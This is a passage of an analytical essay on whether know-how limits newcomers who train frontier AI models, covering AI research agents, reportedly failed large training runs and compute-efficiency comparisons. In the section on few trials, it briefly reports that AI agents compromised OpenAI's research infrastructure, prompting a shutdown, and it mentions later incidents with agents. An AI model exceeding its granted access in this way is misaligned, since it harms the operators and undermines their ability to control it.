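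However, the OLMo 2 developers designed their recipe for much longer runs, and a person who spent 12 hours adapting it might also have beaten the original. By the 6ND rule, training the comparison model took about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training Llama 3.1 405B took about 130,000 times as much. Four GPUs are also unlikely to break down in 12 hours, so the test hardly involved keeping a cluster running.

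The agents' results varied more in another task, where they had to choose data. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on any mixture of 15 public datasets, to prepare it for a fixed later stage. The model trained by Opus 5.5 averaged 31.9% on three hidden tests, compared with 17.5% for a published human mixture. But five agents did worse than a mixture with equal shares of every dataset, and four of those left the model worse than it would have been without the extra training. The Kimi K3 agent that had beaten the pretraining recipe was one of the four, so how much an agent helps a newcomer depends on both the model behind it and the task.

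The person who discussed failed runs with Dwarkesh doubted that AI would soon fully automate the writing of kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. Even NVIDIA's engineers had needed a long time to optimise them for the company's Blackwell chips. *Singularity-Bench* gives some evidence against this doubt. In 12 hours, Opus 5.5 built software for serving a 320-billion-parameter model on Blackwell chips, and this software earned 41% more simulated income per GPU-hour than the open package SGLang. But the agent's software had to support only one model, whereas SGLang has to support many. Six of the 11 agents also scored zero.

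### Running experiments

OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on the company's own metrics, as Fortune (2026) points out. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

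OpenAI's account of daily work is more relevant to training know-how. Between January and August 2026, its researchers increasingly used agents for technical help and for monitoring runs. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. People often pick up unwritten know-how through this kind of contact, so agents seem to have replaced some of that know-how. But these agents have OpenAI's own code and systems to work with and experienced people nearby when they fail, both of which a newcomer would lack.

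Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents harder questions with no fixed score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers, neither about pretraining. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPUs. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing four rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Nine of 11 people surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

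The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. This habit could do a lot of damage when an agent chooses data or settings for a large run, where small experiments mislead even experienced teams. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it went much the same way. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the graders knew an AI had written the results. Training a standard design also doesn't require original research, so an agent could fail this test and still be useful to a newcomer.

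Agents may also persist with the wrong goal. *MLE Agents*, a 2026 report on agents that test changes to recommendation models, describes an early version that failed eight times in a row at tuning the optimizer before engineers redirected it to the architecture. The engineers also found that the score the agent was trying to raise rewarded trivially predictable results. Yandex's engineers had found a similar problem with their held-out loss, and in both cases a person had to question the target.

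Anthropic has tried to measure judgment more directly. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and asked models for the next step without showing them what happened afterwards. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Novices probably take more wrong turns than Anthropic's researchers, so they might benefit more from the advice, but they would find it harder to tell when to ignore it.

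### Deciding about a run in progress

The most impressive reported case of an agent solving a live problem also comes from Anthropic. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two to three days. However, this is a single success that the company chose to publish, and Claude had thousands of jobs to experiment on, which it would not have in a frontier run because that is a single job.

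*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic effort at Amazon to check the software used to train newly released models. An agent chooses which checks to run and traces the causes of failures. A person approves its plan, decides on critical changes and confirms each problem. Across five models and three training frameworks, the system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. In one, the software that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of a weight table in each of the model's 32 experts. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

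One of Amazon's checks compares the gradient g from a single training step with a reference gradient from independent code:

error = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The double bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers. The check fails if the error is more than four times the level that rounding and normal variation between runs produce. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, this threshold narrowly separated errors without a known fault, which reached at most 3.44 times that level, from errors produced by the faults that the check caught, which were at least 4.35 times that level.

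Much of this system's skill is in its checks, which are ordinary software. The checks and trial runs found 57 of the 61 problems, and the agent found the other four, including the swapped tables, mostly by reading code. The agent contributed more to finding causes, and in 50 cases the diagnosis reached the responsible code. A newcomer could therefore gain a lot from downloading the checks, which Amazon plans to release. But the validated training set-ups used only 8 to 128 GPUs, and the gradient check needs a trusted version of the same model. No such version existed for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the system couldn't verify its layers. A team designing a new frontier model would have the same problem.

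Evidence from larger clusters is more preliminary. *ARGUS* (2026) describes monitoring software for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. Engineers still have to confirm the cause of a fault, but in early trials agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes. The agents in *SIGMA* (2025) guess which machine is at fault, compare its measurements with those of other machines, isolate it and watch whether the job recovers. Ordinary software, such as the tool Salpekar and colleagues describe, can already do some of this. But SIGMA's agents also write new detection rules, which could help most on new hardware, where a team otherwise depends on its own staff.

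AI agents have struggled with faults that leave few clues. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested them on cloud services rather than training clusters. In a train-ticket application, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 88% of the easy faults but none of the hard ones, in which every service could look healthy. Silent errors in training are difficult for the same reason, though newer models may do better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025.

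*AutoRL* (2026) comes closest to putting agents in charge of a run. Four agents monitor training, three diagnose problems and challenge one another's proposed fixes, and one applies the chosen fix, either while training continues or from a checkpoint. The system is for reinforcement learning, not pretraining. Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which a model learns from scored attempts. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up or pause.

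### Learning from what experts do

An agent might also help a team write down what its experts can't explain. Cho, Funk and colleagues tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They gave GPT-4o a set of 320 recorded conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake. Each came with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model then wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

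They then asked 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to reply to pupils' mistakes, giving them different guides or none. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the experts' own guide the gap was 0.43, and with the guide based on conversations it disappeared (−0.09).

This is evidence that a model can find patterns in expert behaviour that the experts left out of their own account. But the improvement over the experts' guide came mainly from more caring replies, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The new guide included steps that an expert could easily have stated if asked, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort. The same model wrote the guide and scored the replies, although Cho and colleagues got consistent results with other models.

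GPT-4o's guide was no better than the experts' when it had no recorded conversations to learn from. A similar guide to rescuing training runs would need hundreds of decisions, with a record of what the engineers saw each time. K2-Horizon's developers made only 40 deeper rollbacks in an entire run. Rollbacks are also harder to judge than a tutor's replies, which a reader can assess in a minute, because their effects may take days to appear and nobody sees what would have happened without them. The method looks more promising for frequent decisions, such as which alerts to investigate, though few outsiders have those records either.

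### Few trials and private logs

Agents do best when they can try many things and quickly measure the results. A live frontier run allows few trials, whether an agent or a person is in charge, and mistakes are expensive. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, unnecessarily rolling back a 16,000-GPU run by one day wastes about $770,000. An agent could practise on thousands of small runs with deliberately introduced faults, far more than any person could. But it would practise only on faults that somebody had thought to introduce, and large runs also fail in new ways.

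An agent that can repair a cluster also has enough access to damage it. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Those agents weren't managing a training run, but the shutdown shows how disruptive losing control of an agent can be. A team without veterans would struggle to notice an agent's mistakes.

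The other objection is that a public model has probably learned about large runs mostly from public texts. It can recall the OPT and BLOOM logbooks faster than a newcomer can read them, but frontier companies keep their logs private. The results on four GPUs suggest that an agent can rediscover some of what the private logs contain by experiment, but experiments at that scale can't reveal what appears only on 16,000 GPUs.

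Developers can also restrict what their public models do. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted in Willison (2026), the company limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines or distributed training infrastructure. Opus 5.5, a later model, still did well at the small pretraining task, so any such limits on it don't cover all work of this kind. A developer can't add restrictions to a model that others have already downloaded, but the downloadable models mostly did worse in *Singularity-Bench*.

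Frontier companies have the logs, unrestricted access to their own models and engineers who can correct an agent's mistakes, so automation could widen their lead. Suppose a leader has a goodput of 0.95 and a compute multiplier of 1, while a newcomer has the 0.55 and 0.5 used earlier. The leader gets about 3.5 times as much useful compute from each chip. If a public agent raises both of the newcomer's numbers to 0.8, the lead shrinks to about 1.5 times. But if the leader's private agents also find methods that double its multiplier, the lead grows to about 3 times.

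Goodput can't exceed 1, so agents that keep clusters running help newcomers more than leaders, who have little waste left to remove. Compute multipliers, which come from better methods, have no such ceiling, but finding those methods takes experiments. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. A newcomer with equally good agents could still fall behind because it has fewer processors for testing the agents' ideas.

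## Large runs reported to have failed

Some of the richest AI companies have had disappointing results from very large training runs. A shortage of processors can't easily explain this, but missing know-how might, though only for some kinds of failure. In a breakdown, the run never produces a usable model because it keeps crashing or diverging, or because the team gives up on it. A weak model comes from a run that finishes but performs much worse than it should for the compute used. A shelved model performs about as well as expected for its compute, but the company drops it because it costs too much to operate or because another strategy looks better.

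The shelving of a model is weak evidence about training skill. A breakdown or a weak model suggests missing know-how if a better team could have succeeded with the same machines. Nobody tests this directly, so outsiders have to infer the cause from leaks and company statements.

Pauses for safety or security don't belong in any of these categories. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after further incidents with its agents. That month, Mark Zuckerberg also said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Containing a model takes skill too, but these companies paused or delayed work because of what their models might do, not because they couldn't train them.

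### Meta's Behemoth

Behemoth was the largest of Meta's Llama 4 models, with 288 billion active parameters according to *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025). Meta planned internally to release it in April 2025 but released two smaller models instead. Meta then moved the date to June, and later to "fall or later", according to *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). It had never publicly committed to a date.

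Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that Meta was delaying Behemoth, its flagship AI model. Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) reports that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly and that staff doubted it was enough of an advance to release. According to Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ*, training problems had held back its performance. Meta publicly called Behemoth "one of the smartest LLMs".

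Meta's Behemoth run seems to have produced a weak model rather than broken down, since Meta could still use the model to teach its smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that Behemoth took more than three times as much compute as GPT-4, but notes that it didn't clearly beat the best rival models on benchmarks.

The most detailed explanation comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) call Behemoth a failed run and blame the data, two design choices, and the way Meta tested ideas.

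One of the design choices was chunked attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons. Chunked attention divides the text into blocks of c tokens and compares tokens only within a block, which takes about nc/2 comparisons. With 65,536 tokens and blocks of 8,192, that is an eighth of the work. But the first token in each block can't be compared with anything before it. Some of Behemoth's layers covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think there were too few of them for the model to follow a line of reasoning longer than one block. They also believe Meta lacked the tests on long texts that would have exposed the problem.

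The other choice was expert choice, the routing method that can leak information from later tokens. Patel and colleagues point to a further drawback, which appears when people use the model. If T tokens share E experts and each token should get K experts on average, each expert takes

N = K × T / E

tokens. Suppose there are 128 experts and K is 1. In training, a batch of 16 texts with 8,192 tokens each lets every expert pick its favourite 1,024 tokens out of 131,072. When the model writes replies to 64 users, it processes only one new token per user at a time, which leaves half a token per expert. The experts can no longer choose as they did in training. Meta switched to ordinary routing partway through the run, which is common with this method, but Patel and colleagues say that the model ended up meaningfully worse than if it had used ordinary routing throughout.

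They also say that Meta changed its data mid-run, from public web crawls to text from its own crawler. The new text was generally better, but the team had never cleaned and deduplicated it at that scale. Groups inside Meta disagreed about research direction, and some architecture changes went into the model without proper tests.

If this account is right, Meta mainly lacked the discipline to test one change at a time. Public handbooks already advised this, so the skill was hardly tacit, though a large organisation may find it hard to make it routine. Meta's engineers had shown the year before, with Llama 3.1 405B, that they could keep a large run going.

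But Patel and colleagues present these causes as their own belief and name no sources for them. The rumour about expert choice that Dwarkesh passes on doesn't confirm their account, because it may have come from the same people.

There are also other explanations. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* connects the delay with the rise of reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Behemoth may have been reasonable by the standards of the year Meta designed it. Some of the difficulty may have come after pretraining. Lockwood's *Llama 4* quotes Meta as saying it had to discard 95% of the examples for one later stage, compared with 50% for smaller models.

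Assessments of Meta's next model, Muse Spark, also differed. Artificial Analysis ranked it just behind the leaders in April 2026, but *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) found that it trailed two open Chinese models on most benchmarks. The paper attributes this to a temporary setback from rebuilding the whole team rather than a failed run.

### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

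DeepSeek's case is closer to a breakdown. Olcott and Wu (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* that Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of NVIDIA's after it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Three people told them that persistent technical problems with the next model, R2, made DeepSeek return to NVIDIA for training and use Ascend only to run the finished model. Two said that Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but that even with their help DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run. Neither company responded to a request for comment.

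The sources don't say how large the attempted runs were, or whether they crashed, diverged or were just too slow. The chips were one of several reported reasons for R2's delay. One person told Olcott and Wu that labelling the data had taken longer than expected. Two months earlier, TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025) had relayed a report that attributed the delay to a shortage of NVIDIA's H20 chips and said that DeepSeek's founder was dissatisfied with R2's performance. These explanations are compatible, since a company short of NVIDIA chips has more reason to try Huawei's.

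Huawei had meanwhile reported two large training projects of its own on Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 processors. By the 6ND rule, training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Huawei reports that the loss never spiked and credits this partly to an extra normalisation step, whose starting scale is smaller in models with more layers.

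Getting good speed from the chips took a lot of tuning. Huawei used pipeline parallelism, so processors that hold later layers have to wait at the start of each step for the earlier layers to finish. If there are p stages and each step divides its data into n small batches, the share of time lost to waiting is

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

Pangu Ultra had 8 stages and, at its largest batch size, 16 small batches, so its processors would have been idle for 7/23, or 30%, of the time. Huawei gave each processor six smaller groups of layers instead of one large group. This effectively multiplies the number of small batches by six and cuts the idle time to 7/103, or 6.8%. Further work on the software raised the useful arithmetic from about 43% to 52% of the chips' theoretical maximum.

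The claim that the run finished is more convincing than Huawei's claims about the model's quality. Pangu Ultra's base model scored 97.0% on RACE-High, a reading test on which Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model scored between 50% and 57%. Yet it did much worse than all three on DROP, another reading test. Different scoring or training on similar questions might explain these uneven results, and the last phase of training included Huawei's own question banks.

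The other project is a better guide to what DeepSeek faced because its model was a mixture of experts about the size of DeepSeek-V3. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei's engineers began with 610,000 tokens per second on about 4,000 processors. They reached 1.46 million on about 6,000 after redesigning how the chips exchange data and use memory. At the original speed, training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 281 days. At the improved speed, it would take 117 days, or about 17 million chip-hours, which is still six times what DeepSeek reported for training V3 on NVIDIA's H800s. A team that hadn't mastered Huawei's tuning would have had good reason to give up even if nothing crashed.

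Huawei also chose its design to suit the hardware, simulating about 10,000 possible models and picking one that ran fast on Ascend chips, while DeepSeek had developed its designs on NVIDIA chips. Huawei's technical reports are also advertisements for its products, and no independent group has repeated these runs.

These cases suggest that even a very skilled team can lack the know-how for unfamiliar hardware, and that a visit from experts may not be enough to supply it. The Glasgow physicists had similar trouble with sapphire. Their first two exchanges with Moscow failed, and a later one succeeded. Some of the knowledge is probably just undocumented. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes two attempts to run finished models on Ascend and reports many faults that are "difficult to find in vendor documentation and costly to rediscover".

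Other companies can learn to train on Ascend chips with practice. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes China Telecom training models on a newer Ascend chip, including one with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 cards. The company had already built several generations of models with Huawei's hardware and software. Its engineers found, for example, that other tasks on the servers' CPUs could delay the Ascend chips, so they reserved some CPU cores to prevent this. DeepSeek, by contrast, had only a few months before its planned launch and could return to hardware it already knew.

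### xAI's rebuilding

In March 2026 Elon Musk wrote that his company xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. The post, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), doesn't mention a training run, though some commentators took it as an admission that xAI's expensive training had failed. Musk was responding to news that two leaders from the coding company Cursor had joined xAI, according to *Elon Musk Admits xAI ‘Wasn’t Built Right’* (Sherry, 2026).

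xAI's known problems were mostly with staff and products. *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that nine of Musk's 11 co-founders had left since 2024, along with about a dozen senior engineers. A project to build an agent for office work had reportedly stopped after its leader left. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* reports that Musk had also conceded that xAI's Grok models were behind their competitors at coding. He described the departures as part of a planned reorganisation.

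Grok 4, from 2025, is more relevant to training skill. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't much better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result. xAI may have used more processors to make up for a lower compute multiplier, meaning less efficient methods. Outsiders can't calculate how much less efficient they were, because estimates of Grok 4's compute range from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

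Grok 4 could equally be evidence that skill is not the limit. xAI started in 2023 and took little more than two years to train a model comparable to those of the leading companies. If sheer computing power was enough for that, money can replace a good deal of know-how.

*Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, by Marcus, instead attributes Meta's and xAI's troubles to larger models and more data having reached their limits as a route to better AI. That could explain why neither company pulled ahead by spending more, but not why they fell behind Google and Anthropic, which also rely on large-scale training.

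### OpenAI's pretraining after GPT-4o

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) claimed in *TPUv7*, published by SemiAnalysis in November 2025, that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. They gave no evidence for this, and used it to argue that Google's TPU chips had passed a test that its rivals had not.

GPT-4.5 is a possible counterexample to the claim. OpenAI released it in February 2025 after a run with about ten times GPT-4's compute, but announced within two months that it would withdraw the model. SemiAnalysis might therefore not count it as broadly deployed, or as successful.

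Whether GPT-4.5 was a weak model or a good one that was shelved depends on what it is compared with. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, fitted a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and extended it to GPT-4.5's estimated compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the trend. By this comparison the run went well, and the model suffered from competition with cheaper ones, such as OpenAI's own o3-mini, which beat it on some tests at about a fiftieth of the price. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Meta and OpenAI may have gained different amounts from the training that follows pretraining.

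Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Anthropic may therefore have had better data or methods for coding, even if OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 well.

OpenAI made at least one mistake in preparing GPT-4.5, according to Patel and colleagues. It tested the model on internal code, assuming that none of this code was in the training data. The results seemed to show the model getting better at generalising. Partway through the run, the engineers discovered that colleagues had copied parts of the code from public sources, so the model had been reproducing some of it from memory.

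OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes the drop to new reasoning methods, without assuming that any run failed. These methods made the training after pretraining so effective that a company could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match an older one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, compute and time than OpenAI could spare while competitors were gaining on it.

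OpenAI was also short of processors for a much larger run. GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. You estimates that an H100 is about three times as fast, so a run with 100 times the compute in the same period would need

25,000 × 100 / 3 ≈ 830,000 H100s

By his estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs of all kinds at the start of 2025, and needed many of them to serve its users.

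Epoch's account fits the public facts better, though OpenAI could have kept a failed run secret. Either way, the claim describes the situation in November 2025 and may no longer hold, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### What companies with ample compute can and can't prove

Behemoth and, less clearly, Grok 4 suggest that a huge cluster doesn't guarantee a correspondingly good model. They don't show that a lack of skill holds everyone else back, because most other organisations have never had enough processors to test this. Meta was also an experienced developer. Its reported mistakes concerned new designs and poor coordination, and a newcomer that copied a proven model would have avoided some of them.

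Rich companies can also afford a failed run. After Llama 4, Meta could hire new people, buy more hardware and start over. A start-up that had spent all its money on one bad run might have closed.

A failed large run would probably never become public. Companies rarely announce that a run went wrong. They can restart it, release the result under a more modest name, or cancel it before anyone outside knows it exists. For example, Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Leaks come mostly from famous companies, because reporters follow them and have contacts there.

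Uneven reporting of failures can make skilled teams look worse than unskilled ones. Suppose experienced companies attempt 20 large runs and two fail, while newcomers attempt ten and five fail. If reporters learn of half the failures at the experienced companies, because those companies are famous, but only one in 20 of the newcomers' failures, they will report an average of one failure by experienced companies and 0.25 by newcomers. Nobody counts the attempts, so the reported cases can't give a failure rate for either group.

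| Case | Outcome | Likely cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Behemoth, 2025 | Weak model | Poorly tested design changes and new data mid-run | Good for the delay, weak for the causes |
| DeepSeek's R2 on Ascend chips, 2025 | Breakdown | Unfamiliar hardware with immature software | Moderate: several unnamed sources, few technical details |
| xAI's Grok 4, 2025 | Competitive, but possibly weak for its compute | Less efficient methods | Weak: compute estimates differ tenfold |
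| xAI's rebuilding, 2026 | No failed run identified | Departures and weak coding products | Good for the reorganisation, none for a training failure |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 2025 | Probably a shelved model | High cost and better returns from reasoning methods | Moderate: the compute figures are estimates |
| OpenAI's other pretraining, May 2024 to November 2025 | Unknown | A change of strategy, or failures kept secret | Weak: one claim without evidence |

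## Measuring know-how by comparing models trained with similar compute

Companies can hide failed runs, but they release many of the models they finish, and outsiders can compare those. If two teams use the same compute and one gets a better model, something other than compute made the difference, and part of it may be know-how. Measuring that part requires converting the gap between the models into a compute multiplier and then ruling out other causes.

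### From a gap in loss to a compute multiplier

Development teams already make this conversion when they test changes to their own designs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the company did so for MAI-Base-1, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. The engineers train their standard design at several sizes and fit a curve to the results:

loss = A × C^(−α) + E

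Here C is compute and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. E is a floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The loss above the floor is called the reducible loss. To calculate a new design's multiplier, the engineers use the curve to find how much compute the standard design would need to reach the same loss, then divide that by the compute the new design used.

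The same arithmetic works for two teams. In an invented example, teams A and B use equal compute and reach losses of 2.00 and 2.03, and the floor is 1.50. Their reducible losses are 0.50 and 0.53, so B's is 1.06 times as large. To catch up, B would have to multiply its compute by 1.06^(1/α), which is 3.2 if α is 0.05 but only 1.8 if α is 0.1. The assumed floor matters too:

| Assumed floor | Multiplier if α = 0.05 | Multiplier if α = 0.1 |
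|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.50 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.60 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

The same gap of 0.03 could therefore mean that B needs 20% more compute or four times as much. A team can estimate α and the floor from its own series of models, but an outsider usually has only one finished model from each company and has to take both numbers from other sources.

The result also depends on whether one measures compute by operations or by training time. Microsoft AI compared its design, which has experts in every second layer, with one that has them in every layer. The design with experts in every layer scored 1.03 by operations but 0.82 by training time, because it ran more slowly on the company's GPUs. Counting operations leaves out the skill of making code run fast, and training time depends on the quality of the hardware as well as on that skill.

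### Three recent base models

Losses from different companies need a common unit, because the usual loss is an average per token and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.00 with tokens that average 4.5 bytes (a byte is roughly one English letter), and another has a loss of 1.80 with tokens that average 4.0 bytes. The usual correction is

bits per byte = loss / (bytes per token × ln 2)

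This gives 0.641 for the first model and 0.649 for the second, so the model with the higher loss per token predicts the text slightly better.

Microsoft AI measured several base models in this way. The test texts were its own internal training code and three sets of material that it had commissioned, so they were unlikely to be in anyone's training data. Three of the models have enough published detail to estimate their compute with the 6ND rule:

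| | Kimi K2 | MAI-Base-1 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 35 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.5 trillion | 30 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Bits per byte: code | 0.2478 | 0.2441 | 0.2401 |
| Questions and answers | 0.4459 | 0.4421 | 0.4344 |
| Science and engineering | 0.4038 | 0.3978 | 0.3939 |
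| Mathematics | 0.3853 | 0.3844 | 0.3788 |

DeepSeek-V4 did best on all four, but it used about 1.55 times as much compute as MAI-Base-1. With α at 0.05 and no floor, that much extra compute should lower the numbers by 2.2%, but the actual differences were between 1.0% and 1.8%. On these assumptions, DeepSeek got 10–20% less from each operation than Microsoft did. But if the floor for code were 0.12 bits per byte, DeepSeek would be about 1.2 times as efficient as Microsoft on code. So the two teams were probably within a factor of two of each other, but these figures don't show which was ahead.

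The test may also favour Microsoft AI, which chose its training data partly by how well models did on similar texts. Its link for DeepSeek-V4 also lacks the word "Base", which appears in its links for Kimi K2 and an older DeepSeek model, so it may have tested DeepSeek's finished assistant instead of the base model. Training a model as an assistant usually makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.

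Kimi K2 is the more surprising case because Moonshot used less than half as much compute as Microsoft, yet its results were at most 1.5% worse. With α at 0.05 and no floor, Moonshot got 1.6 to 2.0 times as much from each operation. The Muon optimizer may explain some of this, since Microsoft used a version of Adam. Microsoft also trained on about 860 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 480 for Kimi K2. Microsoft AI explains that it deliberately trains well past the most efficient point to produce a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A team that does this gets less from each operation, which would look like a lack of skill in a simple comparison.

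Comparing models by size can mislead in the other direction. Microsoft AI points out that one of its older models beat DeepSeek-V3.2 despite having only 62% as many active parameters (23 billion). But the Microsoft model trained on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as the original V3, so its training took about 25% more compute than V3's.

### Hundreds of models and their test scores

Few companies publish losses on a shared text, so larger studies rely on test scores. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and corrected them for guessing. They converted each corrected score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and estimated how much compute, release period and developer each contributed.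 They attributed the rest to the individual model.

Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. An unexplained difference of Δ in log-odds therefore corresponds to a compute multiplier of

M = 10^(Δ / 0.79)

For example, a model that scores 62% when the formula predicts 50% gets a multiplier of about 4.2.

The most efficient large developers got about 61 times as much from their compute as small developers did, but models from a single company differed nearly as much. After allowing for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile from the same developer. A company's people and secrets don't vary that much from model to model, so most of this spread must come from something else, such as what each model was for. Fine-tuning is another likely source, because 770 of the models in the data shared only 211 base models.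 If these factors can produce a 41-fold difference within one company, they can also produce much of the difference between companies.

The ranking of developers is also odd. DeepSeek, which has a reputation for efficiency, has a multiplier of only 2.3, while Microsoft has 60.5. Microsoft was best known in this period for its small Phi models. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, it distilled these from OpenAI's models. A distilled model learns from a stronger model's output, but its training compute count excludes the compute used to train the stronger one. Mertens and colleagues' published coefficients imply that Microsoft was about 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek across all models, but only 1.3 times as efficient among the larger half of the models from major developers.

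One pair from the study shows how much distillation can distort a comparison. Google's Flan-UL2, from early 2023, took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 16.6%. NVIDIA's Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with about 2.5 × 10²¹, a fiftieth as much. Mertens and colleagues attribute the reduction in compute about equally to methods shared across the field and to NVIDIA's own. But that amount of compute is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens. NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting down a much larger model and then training the result to imitate the original. The count leaves out the compute used to train the original, which was far more than the final step took.

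Sometimes a lab doesn't release its stronger model. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic finished Claude 3.5 Opus but didn't release it, and instead used it to generate data to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, anyone who counted only the compute used to train Sonnet itself would overestimate how efficient Anthropic's methods were.

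### What "80–90% compute" leaves open

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Their main comparison is between Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. They estimate that GPT-4.5 was trained with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Llama 2. On those figures, the extra compute would predict a larger improvement than the one observed, which implies that GPT-4.5 was only about a third as compute-efficient as Llama 2.

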